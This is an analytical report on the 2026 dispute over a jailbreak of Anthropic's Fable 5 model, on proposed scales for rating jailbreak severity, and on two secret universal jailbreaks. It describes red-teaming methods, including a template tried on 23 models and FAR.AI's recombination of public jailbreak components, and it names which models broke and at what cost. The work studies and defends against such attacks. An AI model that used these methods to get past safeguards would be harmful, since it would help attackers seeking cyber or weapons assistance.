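David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the administration's position in a post on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Sacks's account was second-hand, based on what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government.

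The partner's credibility is a good reason to believe that the model gave the reported answers, but a much weaker reason to believe that they were dangerous. That depends on what the answers contained and what other models would have provided. Sacks argued that nobody could call a jailbreak "not serious" if it let people operate a cyberweapon. His argument assumes that the jailbreak gave people access to the dangerous abilities, which Anthropic denied.

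It is also unclear what the government was asking for. In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes a demand to block this one technique, which Anthropic could probably have met within days, from a demand that nobody ever jailbreak the model again, which no developer could meet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If that was the demand, Amodei was stating a technical limit when he refused, but his refusal is much harder to defend if officials only wanted Anthropic to block the one technique.

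A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or moving to fix the problem. Thezvi is scathing about the government but agrees that Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case.

Anthropic complained on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. This may well be true, and a government that shuts down a product ought to explain why in writing. But Anthropic also said in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and had confirmed that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. CNAS repeated the phrase "verbal evidence" two weeks later without mentioning the written report, which made the case against Fable 5 look weaker than it was.

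### An outside review arranged by Anthropic

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an excerpt posted by Willison. However, Anthropic chose her and gave her the report privately. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from earlier export controls on hacking tools, so her objection to the new ones was predictable.

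Her description of the experiment is the most useful part of her review, because Amazon or the government could easily have corrected it if it were wrong, and Thezvi had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken. Her conclusion that the model's behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass" is less convincing. Defenders do need AI models to repair code and test the repairs, but Fable 5 had just refused a closely related request. Her argument is really that Anthropic should have let users get this help without a workaround.

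*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter against the controls, which Moussouris also signed, along with about 100 security professionals. The letter said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The latter claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Moussouris said her colleagues in the security industry hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. Their signatures are good evidence that defenders valued the models, but they aren't assessments of what Amazon found.

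According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that administration officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her as reviewer might have helped bring on the order. Her politics have no bearing on which requests Fable 5 refused. But the objection shows why a company in a dispute gains little from choosing its own reviewer, however competent. Anthropic could have asked the government to agree on a reviewer or to name a second one.

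### Amazon's account and the case for concern

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. On June 30, the day the controls ended, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by its security chief, Amy Herzog. Herzog wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were meant above all to stop adversaries doing "deep vulnerability research". She added that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve them, and that the new version gave adversaries no significant new abilities. She didn't mention the jailbreak report or say how serious Amazon had thought the finding was.

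Jassy may not have been very worried about this particular jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it but stressed that every company's leading models concerned him. The Financial Times, as thezvi quotes it, understood that he had raised broader concerns rather than issues specific to Anthropic. People could easily have confused a general worry with a specific finding as the message passed from researchers to executives to officials.

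Few outside experts defended the suspension, and those who did argued mostly from general principles. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that export controls have always covered software, and that a powerful AI model is the kind of technology they exist to govern. *Why the US Government Was Right to Suspend Anthropic's Mythos 5*, by the security vendor Codenotary, stresses that researchers keep finding ways past even well-defended models. It also treats the involvement of export-control officials as a sign of the models' importance to national security, although their involvement shows only that they believed the models were important.

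The strength of the government's response is also poor evidence of severity because officials had other grounds for distrusting Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. According to Nolan, Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

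### What a day of testing could have settled

It would be unfair to judge the decision by what came out later. On June 12, officials had good reason to believe a credible company's report that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They also knew that the model behind those safeguards was exceptionally good at hacking, but they didn't know whether Amazon's method would work on anything difficult.

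CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, could have resolved some of the uncertainty quickly. Within hours, it could have repeated each of the report's requests several times on Fable 5, then tried the same tasks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it had confirmed the comparison with GPT-5.5 by that evening. The government could have checked this itself, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available.

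Testers might also have been able to run a rough version of thezvi's test in a day. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos to look for flaws for weeks, so some probably had suitable examples that they hadn't yet patched. If testers had tried Amazon's method on 20 such flaws and failed every time, the true success rate could still have been as high as 17 per cent, by the same calculation as for Cisco's 50 requests. The test would probably have exposed a jailbreak that unlocked most of Mythos's abilities, but it could have missed one that worked only occasionally.

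Officials still had to decide what to do while the tests were running. Shutting the model down at once makes sense if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the jailbreak gives attackers a serious new ability, L is the harm they would do with it before the tests were finished, and C is the cost of shutting the model down for that time. Nobody has published estimates of these quantities. If, purely for illustration, L were 50 times C, a shutdown would be justified whenever p was above 2 per cent. Officials could therefore have thought the jailbreak was probably harmless and still been right to ask for a pause of a day or two.

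A missed threat could have caused severe harm that was hard to reverse, such as an attack on a bank, whereas Anthropic could restore access to a suspended model. Herrera and Nolan explain that Mythos can find unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks without human help, and that Bessent worried about the financial system.

A false alarm also did harm. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people lost access. Security teams lost the tools they had been using to find flaws in important software, while attackers could still use other models. European politicians quoted by Nolan concluded that their countries shouldn't depend on American AI. Safety research may also suffer lasting damage. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the government, and an Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched".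 Researchers may hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if they think the government might respond by withdrawing the product.

The argument for an immediate pause weakens each day, because the harm from the shutdown grows while testing should reduce the uncertainty. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14 and Moussouris had described the experiment by June 15, but the talks ended on June 16 without an agreement. No evidence published since then shows why Fable 5 had to stay offline for another two weeks.

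The order was also too broad. A way past Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to suspend Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to trusted organisations. AISI's interim findings, which Anthropic had published on launch day, were also more worrying than Amazon's report. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch several times in advance, and the government hadn't objected. If officials considered any jailbreak of a Mythos-class model intolerable, they should have intervened then.

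A short, voluntary pause while CAISI ran the tests would have avoided most of these problems. Officials seem to have wanted something like that, and Anthropic seems to have refused. The company was probably right that the jailbreak was minor, but it was asking the government to leave a potentially dangerous product on the market based on its own assessment. The two sides also had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak, and Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, began drafting one afterwards.

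### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained the new classifier with help from the government. By Anthropic's own measurement, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure does not measure how the classifier would handle a variation designed to avoid it.

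Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is a better judge than the company, but this is Anthropic's summary and it includes no figures. If the summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department ordered the suspension.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how many. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because hardly any requests to repair code come from attackers. If one such request in 100,000 were malicious, a classifier that caught 99 per cent of malicious requests but also blocked 1 per cent of the others would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

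Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest she was wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day. She doesn't measure how much the change hinders them either. Her example of an oversensitive safeguard is a question about bees that set off a biology filter, which isn't evidence about the new classifier for hacking.

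With the fallback to Opus 4.8, defenders still get help from a good model, but the new classifier also gives less protection against attackers. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration, so an attacker sent to it could still do the tasks in Amazon's report. The classifier makes people safer only if Amazon's method would also have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, and no published test shows whether it would have.

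## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

While Fable 5 was under export controls, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July 2026, just after the model returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

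### The four axes

Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain" and measures it against what attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code. A jailbreak gets the top score, 4, if it produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. Help counts for less if it is useful only to novices or is unreliable. For example, if a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only an expert could pick out the three real ones, the attacker still needs expertise.

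Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Because breadth is scored by degree, raters don't have to decide exactly how broad a technique must be to count as "universal".

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. In its June 30 outline of the scale, Anthropic gave low scores to jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries, and high scores to those that work on the first or second try. This axis concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

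Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle category for techniques that standard red-teaming would find. A technique scores 0 if it took months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Because of the "or", a simple trick that a trusted researcher finds in an afternoon and tells only the developer qualifies for both full marks and 0. Full marks would be safer, because somebody else could find it just as quickly.

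### From four scores to one level

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on websites' databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from widely available tutorials.

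Adding the scores makes sense if every point, on any axis, multiplies the danger by about the same factor k. For scores of a, b, c and d, the total danger is then proportional to

k^a × k^b × k^c × k^d = k^(a + b + c + d)

The levels are best read as a rough ranking, because nobody seems to have shown that a point for breadth is worth the same as a point for discoverability, and Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit".

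Since k^0 is 1 in the formula, a zero on one axis doesn't cancel the others, so a famous, easy and broad jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could get a high total. Anthropic prevents this by ending the scoring whenever capability gain is zero and rating the finding CJS-0.

That rule would have helped in the dispute over Pliny's screenshots. If the answers contained nothing new, Anthropic could have accepted that Pliny had found a jailbreak and still rated it CJS-0.

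Raters may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: a single output is serious enough to need a response by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known ones. The first reason is needed because a jailbreak that exposed one catastrophic flaw and nothing else would score 0 for breadth, which keeps the sum down. The ban on lowering stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes.

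### Log4Shell and the changing baseline

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. To illustrate the scale, Anthropic imagines somebody jailbreaking a model to find this flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found it, so the jailbreak is serious. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but the baseline has changed because every scanner now detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

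A CJS level therefore needs a date, just as a success rate needs a model version. The example also suggests that the ban on lowering a level limits only the rater's discretion, since the level can fall when someone rescores the jailbreak against newer tools. The zero applies only to the jailbreak, and Log4Shell itself is still dangerous to anyone running unpatched software.

### The CNAS proposal

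Ben Hayum, who wrote the CNAS briefing of June 26, had proposed a different set of four axes for the US government to use. They cover every kind of dangerous content, and Hayum attached no points or levels to them.

| What the axis measures | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
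| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task | No separate axis | Depth |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful addition. AISI's interim jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions in several areas of hacking but couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task. On Hayum's axes, that jailbreak has fairly wide universality and limited depth. A rater using the CJS would have to record the same information under capability gain or ease of weaponization, and two raters might choose differently.

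Hayum's "unlocks" axis is flawed because it gives a low rating both to barely harmful content and to content that is dangerous but already available. A developer can ignore the barely harmful content, but the dangerous content may be a reason to fix several companies' models together.

Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would apply the axes as part of a standing process for reproducing reported jailbreaks and testing them on other companies' models. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The response to a jailbreak would depend on its rating. From mildest to most severe, the options would be to patch that one jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, or end public access. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers would likely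 target. If this process had existed in June, officials would have had to explain why they went straight to ending public access.

Anthropic said on June 30 that it would use the scale to calibrate its responses to jailbreaks, but it described a response only for the most severe class. For those jailbreaks, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards independently.

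### Lessons from CVSS

CVSS belongs to a US-based non-profit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, and is now in version 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. It scores a flaw by how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage they could do. For nearly two decades it has given software companies, security teams and regulators a common way to describe how serious a flaw is.

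CVSS has worked less well as a guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter's response to Anthropic's outline, cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. CVSS scores, as organisations typically use them, leave out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used to base federal repair deadlines on CVSS, but has replaced it with SSVC, a decision procedure that takes more of this context into account.

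The CJS has a similar gap. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is actively using to devastate power grids or banks, but none of the four axes measures active use, so a rater could raise the level for that reason only at their own discretion. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A developer can't know how every customer has set up its model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Based on experience with CVSS, the newsletter predicts that most won't.

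### Severity and strength of evidence

Both sets of axes measure how serious a jailbreak is if the report is correct, not how likely the report is to be correct. A rater could give the same CJS level to an attack shown only in a screenshot and to one that three laboratories had reproduced. The CJS comes closest to grading evidence in its lower ratings for techniques that need many retries or produce many wrong answers, but those are properties of the technique, and the rater still needs reliable data to judge them.

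Hayum's process handles this better than his axes do because it includes reproducing the attack. The CJS has no equivalent step. A company that adopted it could publish a level without disclosing whether anyone had reproduced the attack, how many attempts that took, or who had checked the output.

A severity rating should come with a separate statement of the evidence, such as "CJS-4 if confirmed; one transcript; nobody has reproduced it", rather than being lowered when the evidence is weak. Suppose that each CJS level is five times as serious as the one below, so that CJS-4 is 25 times as serious as CJS-2. A report with only a one-in-ten chance of describing a real CJS-4 jailbreak then carries two and a half times the expected harm of a confirmed CJS-2. Lowering the first report's rating to reflect the doubt might make it a CJS-2 as well. The two would then look alike, even though the developer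 should test the first immediately and can simply patch the second.

A low level can also rest on weak evidence. A rater could stop at CJS-0 for Amazon's jailbreak because of Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models, but that comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. A rating of "no gain on the tasks tried" would be accurate, but "CJS-0" alone would suggest that someone had ruled out a gain on harder tasks.

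### When every company can point to another

Measuring capability gain against other available models makes sense for one jailbreak at a time, because fixing one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. But suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and someone jailbreaks both. Each company can point to the other's model and claim a capability gain of zero. Both jailbreaks then rate CJS-0, even though attackers have gained something they didn't have a month earlier and fixing both models would remove the danger.

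How often this happens depends on whether "widely available" includes models that answer only after a jailbreak. FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts, but that breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If a rater counts whatever $300 can extract from Gemini as widely available, every company is judged against the worst-defended model, and a company with strong safeguards can excuse many of its own failures by citing a competitor's. Anthropic didn't say whether the eight models in its comparison needed a workaround to reproduce Amazon's demonstration, as Fable 5 did.

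*Jailbreak Evaluation*, a CVSS-inspired framework from the security firm 0din, treats similar evidence in the opposite way from the CJS. It rates a technique as more severe when it has a larger "blast radius", meaning that it affects more models and companies. A jailbreak that worked on ten models would therefore score higher with 0din, but the other nine models could reduce its capability gain on the CJS. Both approaches can be right, because a jailbreak matters less when other models give the same help freely but more when it is what unlocks that help in all of them. In the latter case, every affected company needs to know.

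Before the Fable 5 dispute, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had described this "baselining challenge" as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Raters could partly solve it by publishing two capability gains, one measured against everything attackers can already get and the other against only what they can get without jailbreaking any model. In the example of the two companies, the first gain would be zero and the second would show the danger.

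### Who does the rating

Developers currently rate the jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that developers often use unpublished criteria, which differ so much that one company's most severe finding "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". They also think companies have reason to understate severity, because a successful universal jailbreak damages a company's reputation for safety and a written record of the risk could be used against it in court. Both find jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have some interest in high ratings, but their proposed remedy doesn't depend on trusting them. They support the CJS and want other developers to join it, but they also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert would need its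 leadership's approval and would have to include the case in published statistics. Eventually, a third party would rate jailbreaks instead of the developers.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber's author has a similar worry about companies owning the scale itself, and would prefer to merge it with AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that the security organisation OWASP is developing. The author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so merging the two would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

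An independent rating is little help if other independent raters would score the same jailbreak differently. Software companies and public databases sometimes give the same flaw different CVSS scores, and jailbreak raters have to make harder judgements, such as what an expert attacker could already do without the jailbreak. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same CJS level.

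Such a test would be fairly simple. Raters from several developers, a government institute and universities could independently score the same 50 reports, with the names of the models removed. Simple percentages of agreement would be misleading, because most reported jailbreaks are probably minor. If two raters each put 80 per cent of reports at CJS-0, they would agree on whether a report was above zero 68 per cent of the time by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

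kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 84 per cent of reports, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If some developers also rated reports that named their own models, the same test could show whether they are lenient with themselves.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on August 4 that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Good tests of that kind would help raters judge capability gain, but they aren't a substitute for Hayum's proposed process for handling reported jailbreaks. The White House is not releasing the framework publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, so outside researchers can't check their own ratings against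 it.

The latest proposal also comes from industry. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Those criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Competing developers should find it easier to adopt a scale from an industry body than one from Anthropic, but that body still represents the companies whose models would be rated.

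## Two universal jailbreaks whose prompts were kept secret

On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak can score lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but almost nobody can check a claim when the prompt is secret. In 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Pliny the Liberator each said they had a universal jailbreak that worked on many companies' models, and both withheld the prompts. Barton-Cooper published detailed test results, while Pliny published an announcement and invited experts to examine the technique.

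### A template tried on 23 models

Barton-Cooper's results appeared online in or after August 2026, since they cite the August 3 article on disclosure that Barton-Cooper wrote with Adam Gleave. The AI Frontiers author profile *Rich Barton-Cooper* describes Barton-Cooper as a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research. The jailbreak was a by-product of a 2025 MATS project on monitoring AI agents. A few hours of changes turned a prompt for generating examples of misbehaving agents into a template, a fixed text that gets a model to answer any request inserted into it. All of the template's components were already public.

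Barton-Cooper inserted 179 requests from an existing list, ClearHarm, into the jailbreak prompts and sent them to 23 models from seven companies. The requests concerned hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. As a baseline, the models also received the requests without a jailbreak. Nineteen models were tested twice, once with little or no reasoning before each answer and once with a lot. Each test was a single run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers using StrongREJECT's written instructions, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

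The nine most vulnerable models gave perfect-scoring answers to between 84 and 100 per cent of the requests. They included three DeepSeek models and an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three newer Anthropic models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5) gave no perfect-scoring answers.

The template looks less powerful when the other 14 models are included. Among the 21 models tested with little or no reasoning, the median success rate was 34 per cent. The headline range also uses whichever reasoning setting gave the higher success rate. Kimi K2.5 is among the nine because the template succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time when the model did not reason first, but it succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time when the model did. Barton-Cooper published both figures, and the range fairly describes the risk because an attacker can often choose the easier setting too.

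### Why selective reporting is an unlikely explanation

Barton-Cooper used the same version of the template on every model, made one attempt per request, and reported every model's result, including the zeros. Barton-Cooper finished the template in September 2025, months before several of the models came out, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the 99 per cent success rate on V4 Pro can't come from tuning the template to that model. The choice of requests could still partly explain the rate, because Barton-Cooper doesn't say whether any of the 179 requests were used to refine the template.

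Counting only perfect scores also made false successes less likely. As a further check, a coding agent searched the 3,068 recorded successes for answers that opened with a refusal and found 30, or about 1 per cent. The only success recorded against Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was removed as a result, and was probably a false positive.

But the agent didn't check whether answers that opened without a refusal were wrong or useless, as the Scots Gaelic replies were. It also passed the single success on Grok 4.5 as clean, although Barton-Cooper's notes say that this answer began with a refusal and broke off before the end. And because the audit covered only recorded successes, it couldn't find any that the judge had missed on the models that scored zero.

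The strict scoring rule strengthens the evidence that the template works, but it can also make the models that resisted it look safer than they are. A score of zero means that no answer got full marks, though some answers might still have contained something harmful. Even if the judge made no mistakes, zero successes in 179 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2 per cent, which could be enough for an attacker who kept trying.

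In the baseline test, with requests sent directly, Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179, mostly describing the information as public knowledge. It gave no perfect-scoring answers through the template, which apparently made the model more cautious. The 15 answers also suggest that some requests on the list weren't as harmful as intended, or at least that Anthropic's model didn't treat them that way.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With little or no reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 26 of the 29 hacking requests but only 35 of the other 150. Calling the template universal is reasonable for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it was mainly a hacking jailbreak.

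Barton-Cooper also went further than most jailbreak researchers by having a biologist at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, review some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok models. The biologist found some of the instructions incomplete or scientifically flawed, but judged that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on especially dangerous topics. This is much better evidence of harm than an AI judge's score, but it is one person's opinion on one subject. Barton-Cooper doesn't say how many answers the biologist read, who chose them, or whether the biologist knew where they came from. The review also didn't compare the answers with what a search engine would have provided.

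The test had no preregistered plan, and outsiders can't repeat it without the template. Barton-Cooper gave the template to the affected companies that could be reached, and says safety institutes and affected companies may get a fuller version of the report on request.

### What FAR.AI's leaderboard adds

Gleave's group, FAR.AI, tested many more jailbreaks on fewer models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke mostly public jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined these into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

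The team called an attack a universal jailbreak for a subject, such as chemical weapons or hacking, if it passed three rounds of tests. It had to succeed on half of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones, then on at least 75 per cent of all 72 requests in that subject. The last round reused the 32 requests from the first two, so it wasn't a fully held-out test, but this probably matters little because the earlier pass marks were so much lower.

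| Model | Barton-Cooper's template, little or no reasoning | Template, high reasoning | Timm and colleagues: universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 hand-picked attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 of 179 | 1 of 179 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 of 179 | 45 of 179 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 0 |
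| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 178 of 179 | 174 of 179 | Not tested | Not tested |

Both studies found that recombining known techniques still defeats some leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both also found recent Anthropic models resistant, although they tested different ones. The leaderboard doesn't include DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the attacks Struppek and colleagues tried on it in May had nearly always worked too.

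FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the weakest of the four models, but Barton-Cooper's template hardly worked on it. Both results can be right, because a model can resist one secret template and still be easy to jailbreak in other ways. Barton-Cooper had reported the jailbreak to the company, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025, and the company may have blocked it. Grok 4, one of the easiest models to jailbreak when Barton-Cooper first tried the template, had also become much more resistant by the later test.

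This corroboration is only partial because the leaderboard team never ran Barton-Cooper's template. Gleave also co-wrote the August article with Barton-Cooper, and both argue publicly for stronger safeguards, so the two projects are not fully independent.

FAR.AI checked its judging more thoroughly. It counted an answer as a success only if three automated evaluators all passed it, and five members of its red team labelled 600 answers by hand for comparison. Together, the evaluators agreed with the hand labels on 89.0 per cent of these answers. The evaluators wrongly passed only 2.3 per cent of the failures but missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. Before calculating these figures, the team relabelled the disputed answers without seeing the earlier labels. It relabelled only those answers, so this step could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

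The missed successes matter because of the 75 per cent pass mark. In biology, the evaluators missed about a third of successes. If they missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would register on only about 48 of the 72 biology requests, short of the 54 it needed. The evaluators probably miss incomplete answers more often than complete ones, so the strongest attacks would be undercounted less. Still, the judging may partly explain why FAR.AI's hand-picked attacks included no universal biology jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Grok's resistance is probably also part of the reason, since Barton-Cooper often saw a warning about biological risk in its visible reasoning just before it refused.

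Timm and colleagues concede that they probably missed some jailbreaks but say that this doesn't change the ranking. That is convincing for a gap of 385 to zero, but less reassuring as evidence about the two strongest models. Some of the hand-labelled answers came from earlier Claude and GPT models, but those models were jailbroken so rarely that their answers give little evidence of how many successes the evaluators miss on them.

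From its counts, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker who had its tools and tried random combinations would spend about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost would probably exceed $14,000, if such a jailbreak existed. These estimates leave out the work of building the tools. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which work better on well-defended models. AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of their own tests.

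The announcement exaggerated one result. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the full report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five subjects, and most of those found at random worked in only one subject.

### Pliny's announcement

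On July 24, 2026, Pliny announced a technique that supposedly worked on all models and invited experts to examine it. Nobody independent seems to have published a confirmation. Pliny doesn't seem to have since released the prompt or test results that could take its place.

The announcement alone is fair evidence that Pliny had found something. Pliny had published working jailbreaks before, including one for GPT-5.2 that resembles Barton-Cooper's template, and expert teams nearly always break new models. A reader could reasonably believe the technique worked on several models.

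"All models" is a much bolder claim. A technique is no more likely to work on every model than on the most resistant one. Less than two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had begun trying 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none proved universal in even one subject. One counterexample would refute Pliny's claim, but nobody can look for one without the prompt.

The meaning of "work" is also unclear. Davies reserves "universal jailbreak" for techniques that help someone through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with a model. FAR.AI required success on 75 per cent of requests in a subject. Pliny's technique might meet neither standard and still get at least one forbidden answer from every model, which would be far less alarming.

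The invitation to experts counts slightly in Pliny's favour, because someone without a working jailbreak would risk exposure by inviting inspection. But that risk is small if Pliny can choose the experts or nobody has to publish a failure. The invitation would have been much stronger evidence if Pliny had named an examiner and agreed beforehand that the examiner would publish the result either way.

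### How to check a secret prompt

Pliny and Barton-Cooper could each have settled most of the doubts by privately sharing the prompt with one outside tester. A government institute such as AISI would be a natural choice, since AISI's team already works with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix the jailbreaks it finds.

The tester should choose held-out requests and send each one to the exact model versions named in the claim, the same number of times with the jailbreak as without it. The tester also needs to have the prompt, because a claimant who only passes on the model's answers could rewrite the prompt for every request or get the answers from another model.

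Such a test can take few requests. Suppose a researcher claims a 90 per cent success rate, and the tester requires at least 16 successes out of 20. A jailbreak with that success rate would pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one that works half the time would pass about 0.6 per cent of the time. Checking Pliny's claim on ten models would have taken 200 requests, plus another 200 for the baseline.

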